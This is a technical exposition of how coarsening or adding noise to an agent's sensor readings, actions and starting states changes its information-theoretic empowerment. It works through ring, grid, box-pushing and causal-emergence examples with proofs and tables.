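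### Every merger of the ring

Mergers of the same size can have very different costs, as the ring of four noisy buttons shows. Each button there gives its own reading or the next one round, and the empowerment is 1 bit. First merge neighbours, calling readings 1 and 2 "low" and readings 3 and 4 "high":

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 1 |
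| Action 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Buttons 1 and 3 now give "low" and "high" with certainty. Pressing them equally often transmits 1 bit, so the merger costs nothing.

An agent that presses all four buttons equally often transmits 1 bit before the merger but only half a bit after it. The merged reading still has 1 bit of entropy, but half the presses are of buttons whose result is a coin toss, so *H(S|A)* for the merged reading is half a bit. Both ways of pressing the buttons achieve capacity on the original ring, but only the other one still transmits 1 bit after the merger. This is why the condition for a merger to leave empowerment unchanged requires only *some* capacity-achieving choice, not all of them.

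Suppose the agent presses buttons 1 and 3 with probability *x* each, and buttons 2 and 4 with probability 1/2 − *x* each. For any *x* between 0 and 1/2, the four original readings are equally likely and the agent transmits 1 bit. After the merger it transmits 2*x* bits, which is 1 bit if it uses only buttons 1 and 3, and 0 bits if it uses only buttons 2 and 4. A measure that gives every action the same probability would show a loss of half a bit, even though the agent can still choose reliably between two distinguishable results.

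If we instead merge opposite readings, calling 1 and 3 "odd" and 2 and 4 "even", each button gives an odd or an even reading with probability 1/2 each. All four rows of the merged table are the same, so empowerment is 0 bits. This merger lowers empowerment by 1 bit, the most the bound allows when readings merge in pairs.

There are fifteen ways to group four readings, including leaving them all separate. If we ignore rotations and reflections of the ring, only seven are different.

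| Merged readings | Ways | Readings left | Empowerment (bits) | Largest loss allowed by log₂ *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| One neighbouring pair | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| One opposite pair | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two neighbouring pairs | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two opposite pairs | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Three together | 4 | 2 | 0.32 | 1.58 |
| All four | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The loss depends on neither the number of readings merged nor the number left. A sensor with two readings can keep the whole bit while one with three readings loses half of it. If only one opposite pair is merged, say 1 and 3, the merged reading comes up half the time and reveals nothing about the button. The other half of the time, the reading shows whether the agent pressed one of buttons 1 and 2 or one of buttons 3 and 4. The loss is half a bit, which equals the probability-weighted bound, 1/2 × log₂ 2.

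Merging opposite readings lowers empowerment so much because the ring's buttons differ only in which neighbours they produce. Merging neighbours removes some of the outcome's randomness, which the agent could not control anyway.

### Noisy sensors

A merger is a special case of garbling. In general, processing turns each reading *s* into a new reading *t* with some probability φ(*t*|*s*), and the new channel table is

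$$p(t\mid a)=\sum_s \varphi(t\mid s)\,p(s\mid a).$$

Buscemi calls the original channel "degradable" to the new one. If every φ(*t*|*s*) is 0 or 1, the processing is a merger or a relabeling, and otherwise it adds noise. The same proof works, because *T* still depends on the action only through *S*. The loss is still *I(A;S|T)*, which is at most *H(S|T)*. But log₂ *m* no longer bounds the loss, since noise can make any reading look like any other.

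Suppose the ring's sensor fails at random a quarter of the time and shows a blank. A blank carries no information, and the other readings are unchanged, so empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.75 bits, even though the sensor now has five possible readings instead of four.

Sensor noise adds to noise in the world and lowers empowerment further. If an agent has two buttons, each meant to produce a different result, and the world produces the wrong result 11% of the time, the agent has half a bit of empowerment. If the sensor also misreports 11% of the results, the reading is wrong 19.6% of the time, which is less than 22% because the two errors sometimes cancel. Empowerment then falls to 0.29 bits.

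The data-processing inequality alone would allow any figure up to half a bit. *On contraction coefficients, partial orders and approximation of capacities for quantum channels* (Hirche, Rouzé and Stilck França, 2020) studies sharper versions for both ordinary and quantum channels. A contraction coefficient is the largest fraction of the incoming information that can survive a given kind of processing. For a sensor that flips a two-valued reading with probability δ, this fraction is (1 − 2δ)², or 0.61 when δ is 0.11. At most 0.30 bits could therefore have survived, close to the actual 0.29.

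Contraction coefficients are less useful for mergers. If a merger leaves at least two readings separate, an agent whose actions lead only to those two loses no empowerment, so the coefficient is 1. To find how much empowerment a merger removes, a modeller has to look at which readings the agent's actions produce.

The sensor in the definition of empowerment processes the state, as the second step in the chain *A → R′ → S* from action to state to reading. So no sensor, however good, can raise empowerment above the capacity of the channel from the action to the full state. That capacity depends on what the modeller includes in the state. If the state leaves out the hand that turned the page, for example, no sensor can recover it.

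The inequality doesn't work in reverse, so a modeller can't infer from lower scores that a sensor is coarser. On the open grid, a sensor that shows only the row and one that shows only the column both give 3.46 bits after five steps, yet neither is a processed version of the other. Even if one channel carries at least as much information as another about every possible message, there may be no way to process its output to reproduce the other, as in the counterexamples by Körner and Marton that Buscemi cites.

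The inequality does not cover merging a channel's inputs. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) shows that the intuition that coarse-graining can only destroy information fails for inputs, so merging actions or starting states needs separate treatment.

### Agents that respond to their readings

The results so far assume that the agent chooses its actions in advance. If the agent instead responds to its readings, a coarser sensor affects both the information that guides its actions and the record from which its empowerment is calculated.

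When a person acts on a goal *G* and their actions can affect later states, the goal, actions and states do not always form the Markov chain that the data-processing inequality requires. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a counterexample in which the states are pure noise that no action affects, and the person's single action reports whether the first state matched the goal. The states alone carry no information about the goal. But someone who also knows the action can work out the goal from the first state, so the goal and states are dependent given the action. In a Markov chain from goal to actions to states, they would be independent given the action.

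That example violates the condition but still satisfies the inequality. The earlier lamp, which lights only if the button matches the coin, violates both. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be a lit lamp or a dark one, and the agent always achieves it. The button alone reveals nothing about the goal, because each button serves either goal half the time, but the coin and the lamp together reveal it completely. In a Markov chain, the states could carry no more information about the goal than the actions do, but here the states carry 1 bit and the actions carry none.

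The replacement, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues take from Massey, uses directed information. Write *Aⁿ* for the sequence of actions and *Sⁿ* for the sequence of readings. Then

$$I(G;S^n)\le I(A^n\to S^n).$$

The goal can affect the next reading only through the actions, so for someone who knows the actions so far and the earlier readings, the goal is no further help in predicting it. In symbols, *I(G;Sᵢ|A₁,…,Aᵢ,S₁,…,Sᵢ₋₁)* = 0 at every step. Applying the chain rule in both orders at each step, as in the proof for a single action, and adding up the steps gives

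$$I(A^n\to S^n)=I(G;S^n)+I(A^n\to S^n\mid G).$$

The last term is the information the actions transmit that the goal doesn't account for, such as the effect of random exploration. It can't be negative, so the inequality follows. For the agent that always achieves its goal, this term is zero because the goal and the coin together determine the button. The directed information is then 1 bit, equal to the information the states carry about the goal.

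The same identity shows that coarser readings can't raise closed-loop empowerment. A strategy is a complete rule that gives the next action for every possible record of earlier readings, like the four plans for the coin and the two places. An agent that responds at random can make all its random choices in advance by drawing one strategy *U* at the start and following it. If *U* takes the place of the goal in the identity, the last term is zero, because the strategy and the readings determine every action, and the directed information equals *I(U;Sⁿ)*. Closed-loop empowerment is therefore an ordinary channel capacity, with strategies as the inputs and whole records as the outputs.

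Now merge the readings. Any strategy that works with merged readings is also available to an agent with the original sensor, which can simply ignore the extra detail. And for any such strategy, the merged record *Tⁿ* is a function of the original record, so *U → Sⁿ → Tⁿ* is a proper Markov chain. Let the agent choose among the strategies for merged readings in the way that transmits most. Then

$$\mathfrak{E}_T=I(U;T^n)\le I(U;S^n)\le \mathfrak{E}_S.$$

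The argument is the same if the modeller counts only the final reading.

The log₂ *m* bound no longer holds, however. Suppose a light comes on, red or green at random, and the agent then presses one of thirty buttons, fifteen red and fifteen green, each set numbered from 1 to 15. A button of the same colour as the light produces the outcome with its number, and a button of the other colour produces "fail". An agent that sees the colour can bring about any of the sixteen outcomes, so its empowerment is 4 bits. If the readings "red" and "green" are merged into "light on", every button fails half the time, and empowerment falls to half of log₂ 15, or 1.95 bits. Merging two readings therefore lowers empowerment by more than 2 bits, and the loss grows without limit as buttons are added.

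All of that loss occurs because the agent can no longer use the colour to guide its actions. If the agent still saw the colour and only the record left it out, it could still choose among sixteen outcomes and would keep its 4 bits. Csaky states that the bounds stay the same when policies replace action sequences. That is right if the merger affects only the record and leaves the agent's set of policies unchanged. In that case, merging at most *m* readings into one at each of *n* steps lowers empowerment by at most *n* log₂ *m* bits. This bound is not guaranteed when the agent itself has to act on the coarser readings.

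The argument for sensor noise needs one more step than the argument for merging, because a noisy record isn't a function of the clean one. Suppose a sensor displays a random 0 or 1 generated by its own circuitry, then displays which of two buttons, 0 or 1, the agent pressed. The agent chooses with equal probability between two strategies, pressing the button that matches the random digit or pressing the other one. The noisy record reveals which strategy the agent chose, while a clean record, without the digit, reveals nothing about it. The noisy sensor is better for telling these strategies apart, but it doesn't give higher empowerment. With the clean sensor, the agent can transmit 1 bit by choosing which button to press, and the noisy sensor allows no more than that.

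Derpich, Silva and Østergaard (2013) prove the general case in *Fundamental Inequalities and Identities Involving Mutual and Directed Informations in Closed-Loop Systems*. In a feedback loop, the directed information from the actions to the clean readings is at least as large as that from the actions to the noisy readings, even when the agent responds only to the noisy ones. An agent with the clean sensor can simulate the noise with its own random numbers, so its maximum directed information is at least as high as the noisy agent's.

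The result assumes that the sensor noise is independent of chance events in the world and of whatever drives the agent's choices, and it can fail otherwise. Suppose that in the coin and lamp example the agent's sensor shows only the lamp, so its empowerment is 0 bits. Now add noise to the sensor by having it show a random digit at the start, and suppose the digit always matches the hidden coin. Because the digit reveals the coin, the agent can light the lamp or leave it dark at will, and its empowerment rises to 1 bit.

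## Merging actions or starting states instead of readings

We can coarsen a description of a visitor's movements through an office building in three ways, and each changes the channel table differently. Merging readings, such as recording rooms 204 and 209 both as "second floor", adds columns together. Merging actions, such as treating the stairs and the lift both as "go up", averages rows. Merging starting states, such as recording only that the visitor starts somewhere on the first floor, averages whole tables, because each starting state has its own.

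To merge readings by adding columns, a modeller only needs to know which readings go together. Merging actions or starting states means averaging, so the modeller also needs weights, such as how often "go up" means the stairs or how likely the visitor is to be in each room. The effect on empowerment depends on where those weights come from.

### A merged action is a random choice among finer ones

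Suppose the merged action *b* carries out the finer action *a* with a fixed probability *w(a|b)*. Its row in the new table is then

$$p(s\mid b)=\sum_a w(a\mid b)\,p(s\mid a).$$

The merged action affects the reading only through the finer one, so *B → A → S* is a Markov chain. The processing now happens before the channel instead of after it, and the chain rule gives

$$I(A;S)-I(B;S)=I(A;S\mid B)\ge 0.$$

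The right-hand side is the information carried by the choice within each merged action, which the agent no longer controls. For any way of using the merged actions, the agent could have used the finer ones with the same overall frequencies and transmitted at least as much, so merging actions cannot raise the capacity.

On the ring of four noisy buttons, each button gives its own reading or the next one around. If the modeller merges buttons 1 and 2 into one button that presses each with probability 1/2, and does the same with 3 and 4, one merged button gives the four readings with probabilities 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 and 0, and the other gives them with probabilities 1/4, 0, 1/4 and 1/2. Each row has 1.5 bits of entropy, so the capacity is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 bits. Merging neighbouring *readings* did not reduce the capacity. If the modeller instead merges opposite buttons, 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, both rows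 are uniform and the capacity is 0.

The weights matter too. If the first merged button always presses 1 and the second always presses 3, the agent keeps its full bit.

Merging readings in pairs never lowers the empowerment of an agent that plans in advance by more than 1 bit, but merging actions in pairs can. Suppose sixteen buttons each produce a different outcome and another sixteen all produce "fail". The agent can bring about any of seventeen readings, so its empowerment is log₂ 17, or 4.09 bits. If each working button is merged with a failing one, and pressing the merged button triggers either with equal probability, half of all presses fail and empowerment falls to half of log₂ 16, or 2 bits.

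The proof requires the weights to be fixed. Suppose the lamp lights only if the button pressed matches a hidden coin, and the agent has two merged actions, "match" and "mismatch", carried out by a reflex that senses the coin. Each merged action presses each button half the time, as a fixed mixture could, but empowerment rises from 0 bits to 1 because the button pressed depends on the coin. Empowerment can rise in the same way when the names of actions depend on something the agent can't see.

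Merging inputs can never raise capacity. This is compatible with the result of Rauh and colleagues that coarse-graining inputs need not make a channel worse, because their result uses an order from decision theory that ranks channels by their usefulness for decisions, not by the number of bits they carry.

### Eight states, and a measure that rises

Effective information, which gives every input the same probability, can rise when inputs merge. *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* (Hoel, 2017) uses it to compare descriptions of a system at different scales. The inputs are interventions that set the system to a chosen state, and the output is the system's next state. If a coarser description has more effective information than the finest one, Hoel calls the result "causal emergence".

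His simplest example has eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves to one of those seven with equal probability. The eighth state stays where it is. If an experimenter sets the eight states equally often, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the eight, so it has 3 bits of entropy. Once the intervention is known, log₂ 7 bits of entropy remain if it set one of the first seven states, and none remain if it set the eighth. The effective information is therefore 3 − (7/8) log₂ 7 = 0.54 bits (the paper prints 0.55). Merging the first seven states into one gives a system with two states, each of which always stays where it is, and its effective information is 1 bit.

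Hoel defines an intervention on a merged state as an equal mixture of interventions on its members, which is a merged action with fixed weights, so the capacity cannot have risen. It is 1 bit at both scales because the first seven rows are identical and count as a single action. Merging in stages shows where the extra 0.46 bits come from.

| Stage | Chance of setting state 8 | Information transmitted (bits) | Capacity (bits) |
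|---|---|---|---|
| Eight states, all equally likely | 1/8 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Merge the first seven readings | 1/8 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Merge the first seven interventions as well | 1/8 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Make the two merged interventions equally likely | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Neither merger changes the information transmitted. The whole rise comes from the last stage, where the experimenter chooses state 8 half the time instead of an eighth of the time. An experimenter with the original eight states could have achieved the same rise by choosing state 8 half the time and each of the others one fourteenth of the time.

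The gap widens as the system grows. With a thousand states, of which 999 scramble among themselves, effective information at the fine level is about 0.011 bits, while the capacity is still 1 bit. A gap can also arise without scrambling. Hoel gives a four-state system in which three states all lead to the first and the fourth stays put. Its effective information is 0.81 bits before merging and 1 bit after. This is the earlier case of three buttons for X and one for Y.

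In another of his examples, merging raises effective information but lowers capacity. The first seven states again move only among themselves, but each now has its own transition probabilities. Merging them raises effective information from 0.81 to 1 bit. But the seven rows differ, so an experimenter with access to all the states can also send information by choosing among the seven. Choosing evenly among them transmits 0.30 bits. Using the group of seven 55% of the time and state 8 the other 45% transmits 0.99 bits through the choice between them, plus 55% of 0.30 bits, for a total of 1.16 bits. The original system's capacity is therefore at least 1.16 bits, and merging reduces it to 1 bit.

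According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), later work on causal emergence also requires the merged states to predict the original ones to a set accuracy.

Merging cannot raise effective information when the table is symmetric. On the ring, pressing all four buttons equally often already achieves capacity, so effective information is 1 bit and no merger can increase it. Hoel proves this for all tables whose rows are rearrangements of one another and whose columns have equal sums.

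### What the dispute is about

Hoel claims that the most detailed description of a system can be a less informative causal model than a coarser one. He compares a macroscale to a code, which lets a sender use more of a fixed channel's capacity by sending only some of the possible messages. His "causal capacity" is the highest effective information that any permitted description of the system achieves, and he notes that it cannot exceed the channel capacity.

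The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, called the result "a normalization issue". He argued that a fair comparison must derive the probabilities of the merged states from those of the original ones. In the eight-state example, a uniform choice among the original states picks one in the merged group seven eighths of the time, and with those probabilities the coarse description also gives 0.54 bits. Under this rule a coarse description can never give more bits than the original, because the exact state determines the merged one.

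Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence* that this rule makes the strength of a causal relationship depend on irrelevant detail. To find how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, an experimenter would have to know how many arrangements of atoms count as "up" and how many as "down". If seven times as many counted as "up", the switch would carry 0.54 bits instead of 1. He prefers to treat each scale like a randomized trial, with every option at that scale equally likely. He acknowledged that nobody had proved effective information to be the unique or best measure of causal strength.

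Each has found a real problem with fixing the input probabilities in advance. If they are uniform at every scale, merging inputs can increase the measured information. If they carry over from the finest scale, the result depends on how many ways each option can be realised. Capacity avoids both problems by maximising over the probabilities. It cannot rise when inputs merge, and a reliable switch has a capacity of 1 bit no matter how many arrangements of atoms count as "up", provided they all have the same effect on the bulb.

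*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) compared several measures of causation under several ways of choosing the interventions. It found causal emergence in every case except overall effective information with the probabilities the system itself produces. The paper acknowledges that Aaronson had pointed out this exception, but adds that emergence still appears there for some individual transitions, though not for their average. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) objects to measures that depend on those observed probabilities, arguing that causation should not depend on how often a system visits each state. Capacity doesn't depend on those frequencies if the starting state is fixed.

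### Not knowing where one starts

In the eight-state example, the state was the input, and the experimenter chose it. An agent can't choose its starting state and may not know what it is.

An agent may know its starting state *r* exactly, know something about it, or know only how likely each state is. Salge and colleagues define a quantity for each case. If the agent knows the state, its average empowerment is the state-dependent empowerment 𝔈(*r*) weighted by how often each state occurs:

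$$\mathfrak{E}(R)=\sum_r p(r)\,\mathfrak{E}(r).$$

If it knows only a context *k*, such as "north of the landmark", its table is an average over the states that the context leaves possible, and contextual empowerment is the average capacity of those tables:

$$p(s\mid a,k)=\sum_r p(r\mid k)\,p(s\mid a,r),\qquad \mathfrak{E}(K)=\sum_k p(k)\,\mathfrak{E}(k).$$

If it has no context at all, a single table averages over every state, and its capacity is the context-free empowerment 𝔈_free. The three are always in the order

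$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{free}}\le\mathfrak{E}(K)\le\mathfrak{E}(R).$$

Capdepuy derives this from the convexity of capacity, which means that averaging tables gives a capacity no greater than the average of their capacities. To prove convexity, let *q* be the action probabilities that achieve capacity for the averaged table. Then

$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{free}}=I_q(A;S)\le I_q(A;S,R)=\sum_r p(r)\,I_q(A;S\mid r)\le\sum_r p(r)\,\mathfrak{E}(r).$$

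The first inequality holds because learning the state as well as the reading cannot reduce what an observer knows about the action. The equality holds because an agent that doesn't know the state must choose its action independently of it, so the state alone gives no information about the action. The last step holds because *q* may not be the best choice in every state. Applying the same argument to the states within each context gives 𝔈(*K*) ≤ 𝔈(*R*), and applying it to the contexts gives 𝔈_free ≤ 𝔈(*K*).

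### The average falls, but one state's score can rise

This ordering concerns averages. Suppose an agent can start in state *x* or *y* and has two actions, *a* and *b*. In *x* the actions give different readings, so the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. In *y* both give reading 1, so the agent has 0 bits. The table shows the probability that the reading is 2.

| | In *x* | In *y* | In *x* or *y*, equally likely |
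|---|---|---|---|
| Action *a* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action *b* | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 1 | 0 | 0.322 |

An agent that cannot tell *x* from *y* does best by choosing *b* two fifths of the time. Reading 2 then appears a fifth of the time, so the reading has 0.722 bits of entropy. Once the action is known, 0.4 bits remain, because the result of *b* is uncertain. The difference is 0.322 bits, or log₂ 1.25, the same as when the buttons worked in only one of two places and only the final reading counted. This is below the average of 0.5, as the theorem requires, but above the value of *y*.

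In 2008, Klyubin and colleagues wrote that the empowerment of a specific state is never smaller than the value calculated for a distribution over states. Their formal inequality, which is about averages, is correct, but *y* is a counterexample if the remark refers to each state separately.

The difference can change which state an agent prefers. Let *z* be a third state with 0.25 bits of empowerment. This could happen if the agent can choose reliably between two results, but its choice reaches the sensor only a quarter of the time. An agent that can tell all three states apart ranks *z* above *y*. An agent that confuses *x* and *y* gives both a score of 0.322 bits and ranks *y* above *z*. That score correctly measures what the agent can achieve without knowing where it is, but it overstates what the agent can do if it is at *y*.

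The merged score also depends on how often the agent is in each state. If it is in *x* nine times out of ten, the score is 0.76 bits, and if it is in *x* only one time in ten, the score is 0.05 bits. A real agent's starting state often results from its own past behaviour, so the capacity of a merged state can depend on how the agent behaves, unlike the capacity of a single state. On Capdepuy's row of three cells, an agent equally likely to be at either end has 0.58 bits. If it has just moved left twice, it must be at the left end whatever its sensor shows, and it has 1 bit.

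Merging two starting states that each have 1 bit of empowerment can even leave 0 bits. This happens in the hidden-coin problem when the two sides of the coin are the starting states, because each action has opposite results in the two states.

### How much knowing the state can add

Capdepuy divides the benefit of a context into two parts. The passive part is what the agent gains from using the context to interpret the reading while choosing its actions as before. If *p\** is the action distribution that achieves context-free capacity, this part equals *I(A;C|S)* under *p\**, where *C* is the context. It cannot exceed the information the context carries about the state. The active part comes from choosing different actions in different contexts.

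The thirty red and green buttons, which work only if their colour matches the light, show both parts of the gain. An agent that can't see the light achieves its 1.95 bits by pressing all thirty equally often. If it keeps doing that but learns the colour of the light, it can also tell, whenever the reading is "fail", that it pressed a button of the other colour. The information rises to 2.95 bits. This passive gain is exactly 1 bit, all the information the colour contains. The agent gains another 1.05 bits, reaching 4, by choosing its buttons to suit the light. Capdepuy could not find an upper limit on the total gain. No limit can depend only on how much information the context carries, because adding more buttons of each colour increases the gain indefinitely while the colour remains a single bit.

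Merging starting states loses no empowerment if one choice of action probabilities achieves capacity in all of them and, under that choice, knowing the state as well as the reading gives no more information about the action than the reading alone. This is true of any states with identical tables and of some with different tables. For example, if the two actions give readings 1 and 2 in one room and readings 3 and 4 in another, an agent that doesn't know which room it is in still has 1 bit of empowerment, because each reading corresponds to only one action.

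Salge and colleagues call a context optimal if it has the lowest entropy among those that give as much empowerment as knowing the state. Capdepuy looked for compact contexts on an eight-by-eight grid where the agent's sensor shows only which sides of its cell are walls. With no context, the agent's one-step empowerment averaged about 0.25 bits. With its last move and current wall reading as context, it had 0.69 bits. That context had 3.86 bits of entropy, but an algorithm could merge the combinations of move and reading into six contexts with about 2 bits of entropy and still reach 0.69 bits. Nearly half of the information in the agent's recent history was therefore irrelevant to its control over the next reading.

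Merging states can also change the empowerment of unmerged starting states. Suppose that every action at a third state, *r₀*, leads to *y*. Two-step empowerment from *r₀* is 0 bits, because neither the first action nor the second makes a difference. If the modeller merges *x* and *y* and treats them as equally likely, two-step empowerment from *r₀* becomes 0.322 bits in the model. The convexity theorem does not prevent this, because an agent that has come from *r₀* is certain to be at *y*, so the equal weights are wrong for it.

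## How the choice of sensor changes which states score highest

An agent that seeks empowerment needs to know which reachable state scores highest. The data-processing inequality guarantees only that a coarser sensor never gives a state a higher score than the finer one does. Merging sensor readings may lower one state's score a lot and leave another's unchanged, so the inequality doesn't determine which state scores highest.

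Suppose a sensor in a deterministic world has six possible readings. From state *p* the agent can bring about any of readings 1 to 4, and from state *q* it can bring about 5 or 6, so *p* scores 2 bits and *q* scores 1. Now replace the sensor with one that shows readings 1 to 4 as "low" but still distinguishes 5 from 6. Every action at *p* gives "low", so *p* scores 0 bits while *q* still scores 1. Neither score has risen, as the inequality requires, but an agent that chooses the higher-scoring state would now go to *q* instead of *p*.

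### Rankings that survive every merger

For an agent that plans in advance, merging at most *m* readings into one lowers a state's empowerment by at most log₂ *m* bits, so *p*'s lead over *q* can shrink by at most that much. In the example, *p* leads by 1 bit, and merging four readings into one can remove up to 2 bits. Merging readings only in pairs can remove at most 1 bit, so it could have brought *p* level with *q* but not below it.

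For some pairs of states, no merging of readings can reverse the ranking. Suppose each row of *q*'s table is a row of *p*'s table or a weighted average of its rows. An agent at *p* can then imitate everything an agent at *q* can do, so *q* can't score higher. Merging readings adds up the same columns in both tables, so the imitation still works and *p* still scores at least as high. The same holds if the new sensor adds noise to the old readings.

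In a deterministic world, imitation means that the agent can reach from *p* every reading it can reach from *q*. If that fails and the agent can reach at least two readings from *q*, some merger gives *q* the higher score. Let *y* be a reading that the agent can reach from *q* but not from *p*. A sensor that shows only "*y*" or "not *y*" gives *q* 1 bit and *p* 0 bits, however far ahead *p* was before. If the agent can reach only one reading from *q*, then *q* scores 0 under every merger.

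In the ten-by-ten maze, merging sensor readings can reverse the ranking of some pairs of cells but not others. Over one step, a dead end has an empowerment of 1 bit and a junction open on every side has 2.32 bits. If the dead end opens directly onto the junction, an agent at the junction can reach both cells that an agent in the dead end can reach, so no merger can put the dead end ahead. If the two are further apart, a sensor that shows only whether the agent is in that dead end gives the dead end 1 bit and the junction 0.

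### The box-pushing experiment

In 2005 Klyubin and colleagues compared two sensors by adding one box to their infinite grid. They kept the agent's five actions and calculated its five-step empowerment for each starting cell near the box. In some versions the box is fixed, and an agent that walks into it stays where it was. In others the agent moves into the box's cell and pushes the box one cell further in the same direction. The sensor shows either the agent's position alone or the positions of both agent and box. Combining the two kinds of box with the two sensors gives four scenarios, each with its own map of scores.

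| | Sensor shows the agent | Sensor shows the agent and the box |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box | The same map |
| Pushable box | 5.93 bits everywhere | 5.93 to 7.79 bits, higher near the box |

The score on an empty grid is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. All four maps have this value in cells more than five steps from the box.

A fixed box lowers the scores around it because it blocks some of the agent's paths. The minimum, 5.86 bits (log₂ 58), occurs in the cells next to the box. An agent there can't enter the box's cell, and it can't reach the two furthest cells in that direction because going around the box takes two extra steps. The box's own cell is an exception, since an agent that starts there can reach all 61 cells.

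The agent can still reach every position when the box is pushable. If the sensor shows the box, the agent can often reach the same cell by different routes that leave the box in different places, and each combination of agent and box positions counts as a separate reading. The highest score, 7.79 bits, corresponds to about 221 combinations.

The position sensor merges readings of the position-and-box sensor that differ only in the box's position, so the inequality applies across each row of the table. With a fixed box, the merger doesn't change empowerment, because the box's position never varies and each reading of one sensor matches exactly one reading of the other. With a pushable box, the merger lowers empowerment by up to 1.86 bits near the box, but doesn't change it in cells from which the agent can't push the box in time. The inequality doesn't relate the two rows, because they describe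 different worlds.

Salge and colleagues point out that seeing the box lets the agent tell more states of the world apart, but not produce more of them. This difference in sensing alone determines whether an agent seeking empowerment approaches the box or has no reason to prefer one cell over another.

An object can also affect the scores without appearing in the sensor reading. Klyubin and colleagues note that an agent with no sensor for a fixed box could still infer from the change in its channel table that something in the world had changed. A pushable box that the agent can't see doesn't change the table, because it never affects where the agent ends up.

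### A full reversal next to a wall

In the published maps, hiding the pushable box from the sensor turns a preference for states near the box into indifference. With one wall added, hiding the box reverses the preference. In two steps instead of five, an agent with the box immediately to its east can reach 13 cells, as it can anywhere on the open grid. It can reach three of these cells with the box either in its original place or one cell further east: its own starting cell and the cells just north and south of the box's original place. For example, it can end at its starting cell by standing still twice, or by pushing the box and stepping back. A sensor that registers both positions therefore distinguishes 16 combinations of agent and box position, or 4 bits, against log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits far from the box.

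A wall on the west side of the agent's starting cell puts two cells out of reach, leaving 11 positions and 14 combinations. The starting cell then scores log₂ 14 ≈ 3.81 bits if the sensor shows the box, which is more than the open grid, but log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits if the sensor shows only the agent's position, which is less than the open grid.

A sensor that leaves out part of the state can also give a score of zero to an agent that has plenty of influence. In 2008 Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for a cart with a hinged pole on top. The agent pushes the cart left or right ten times, and the sensor then records the pole's angle. Once the pole leans too far, it falls whatever the agent does, and empowerment drops to 0 bits. But the pushes still move the cart. With the paper's values for mass, force and time, ten pushes in one direction move a cart with a fallen pole about 1.6 metres,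 so ten pushes left and ten pushes right end more than three metres apart. If the sensor also recorded the cart's position, the fallen state would score at least 1 bit. In this model, an agent that seeks empowerment balances the pole partly because the sensor records only the angle.

### Sensors that make every state equal

Merging readings can only lower scores, but even the most detailed sensor available may fail to distinguish between states. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the action sequence or the entropy of the reading, so empowerment is at most the logarithm of the number of action sequences or the number of readings, whichever is smaller. When every state reaches the same limit, they all score the same.

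Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent that senses every action it has taken as well as its position. Each action sequence then counts as a separate outcome, so every state has the same five-step score, 5 log₂ 5 ≈ 11.6 bits, and the score gives the agent no reason to prefer one state over another.

The two-step example shows what happens between the extremes. Each sensor in the table is a merger of the one above it.

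| Sensor | Cell beside the box and the wall (bits) | Open grid (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Position, box and past actions | 4.64 | 4.64 |
| Position and box | 3.81 | 3.70 |
| Position | 3.46 | 3.70 |
| The same reading whatever happens | 0 | 0 |

Both columns fall from top to bottom, as the inequality requires. The difference between them follows no such rule. It is zero for the finest and coarsest sensors and changes sign in between.

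An empowerment map can also be flat because the agent can do too much. Salge and colleagues consider a maze of a hundred cells with a horizon of a hundred steps. The agent can get from any cell to any other in that time, so every cell scores log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits. They call the general problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". Agents that know and can do everything see no structure in the world that matters to them, and must act through figures with limited knowledge and power, as the gods did through human fighters in the Trojan War. They conclude that an empowerment map is useful only if the agent's sensing and acting are limited, but leave open how limited each should be.

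In the maze, the flat map is accurate because over a hundred steps no cell gives the agent more control than another. A shorter horizon would make the map informative again. A sensor that records actions also produces a flat map, but it gives the same 11.6 bits even to an agent in a cell with walls on all four sides, where every move fails. The position sensor gives that agent 0 bits, so the 11.6 bits reflect only a memory of which moves the agent tried.

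One way to exclude such cases is to count only the influence that passes through the world. Csaky defines "state-mediated observation control" as the part of an agent's influence on its observations that works by changing the state of the environment, reasoning that an agent that writes directly to its own sensor learns little about the world. This excludes the walled-in agent's influence if the record of its actions is inside the agent. If the modeller treats the record as part of the environment, like a logbook on a table, writing in it changes the environment's state and counts in full. The result therefore depends on where the modeller draws the boundary between agent and environment.

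Recording every reading instead of only the last comes closer to recording the agent's actions. Salge and colleagues make this point about what they call interleaved empowerment, where some readings come before the last action, and say that the score then partly reflects how rich the agent's action history is. On the open grid, a record of positions is equivalent to a record of actions. In a maze the two differ, because an agent that walks into a wall leaves the same list of positions as one that stands still, so the score from a record of positions can still differ between open and enclosed cells.

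### Evolving a sensor

An agent can raise its empowerment by moving to a better state or by acquiring a better sensor. Klyubin and colleagues studied the second option in their companion paper *Empowerment* and extended the work in 2008. In their model, a source in the middle of an infinite grid emits a signal that weakens with distance, and the agent moves one cell at a time or stays put. Its sensor has sampling points at fixed positions around its body and reports which point receives the strongest signal, with ties broken at random. The number of possible readings therefore equals the number of points.

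The experiments used an evolutionary algorithm to find the best arrangement of points for each starting position. It began with five random sensors. In each generation, the five best produced five offspring each by adding or deleting points, and the five best of parents and offspring survived. The authors ran this at least ten times for a thousand generations. A sensor could have at most 20 points, all within a 21-by-21 square around the agent, and its fitness was

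$$F=\mathfrak{E}_4-0.001\,|S|,$$

where 𝔈₄ is four-step empowerment and |*S*| is the number of points.

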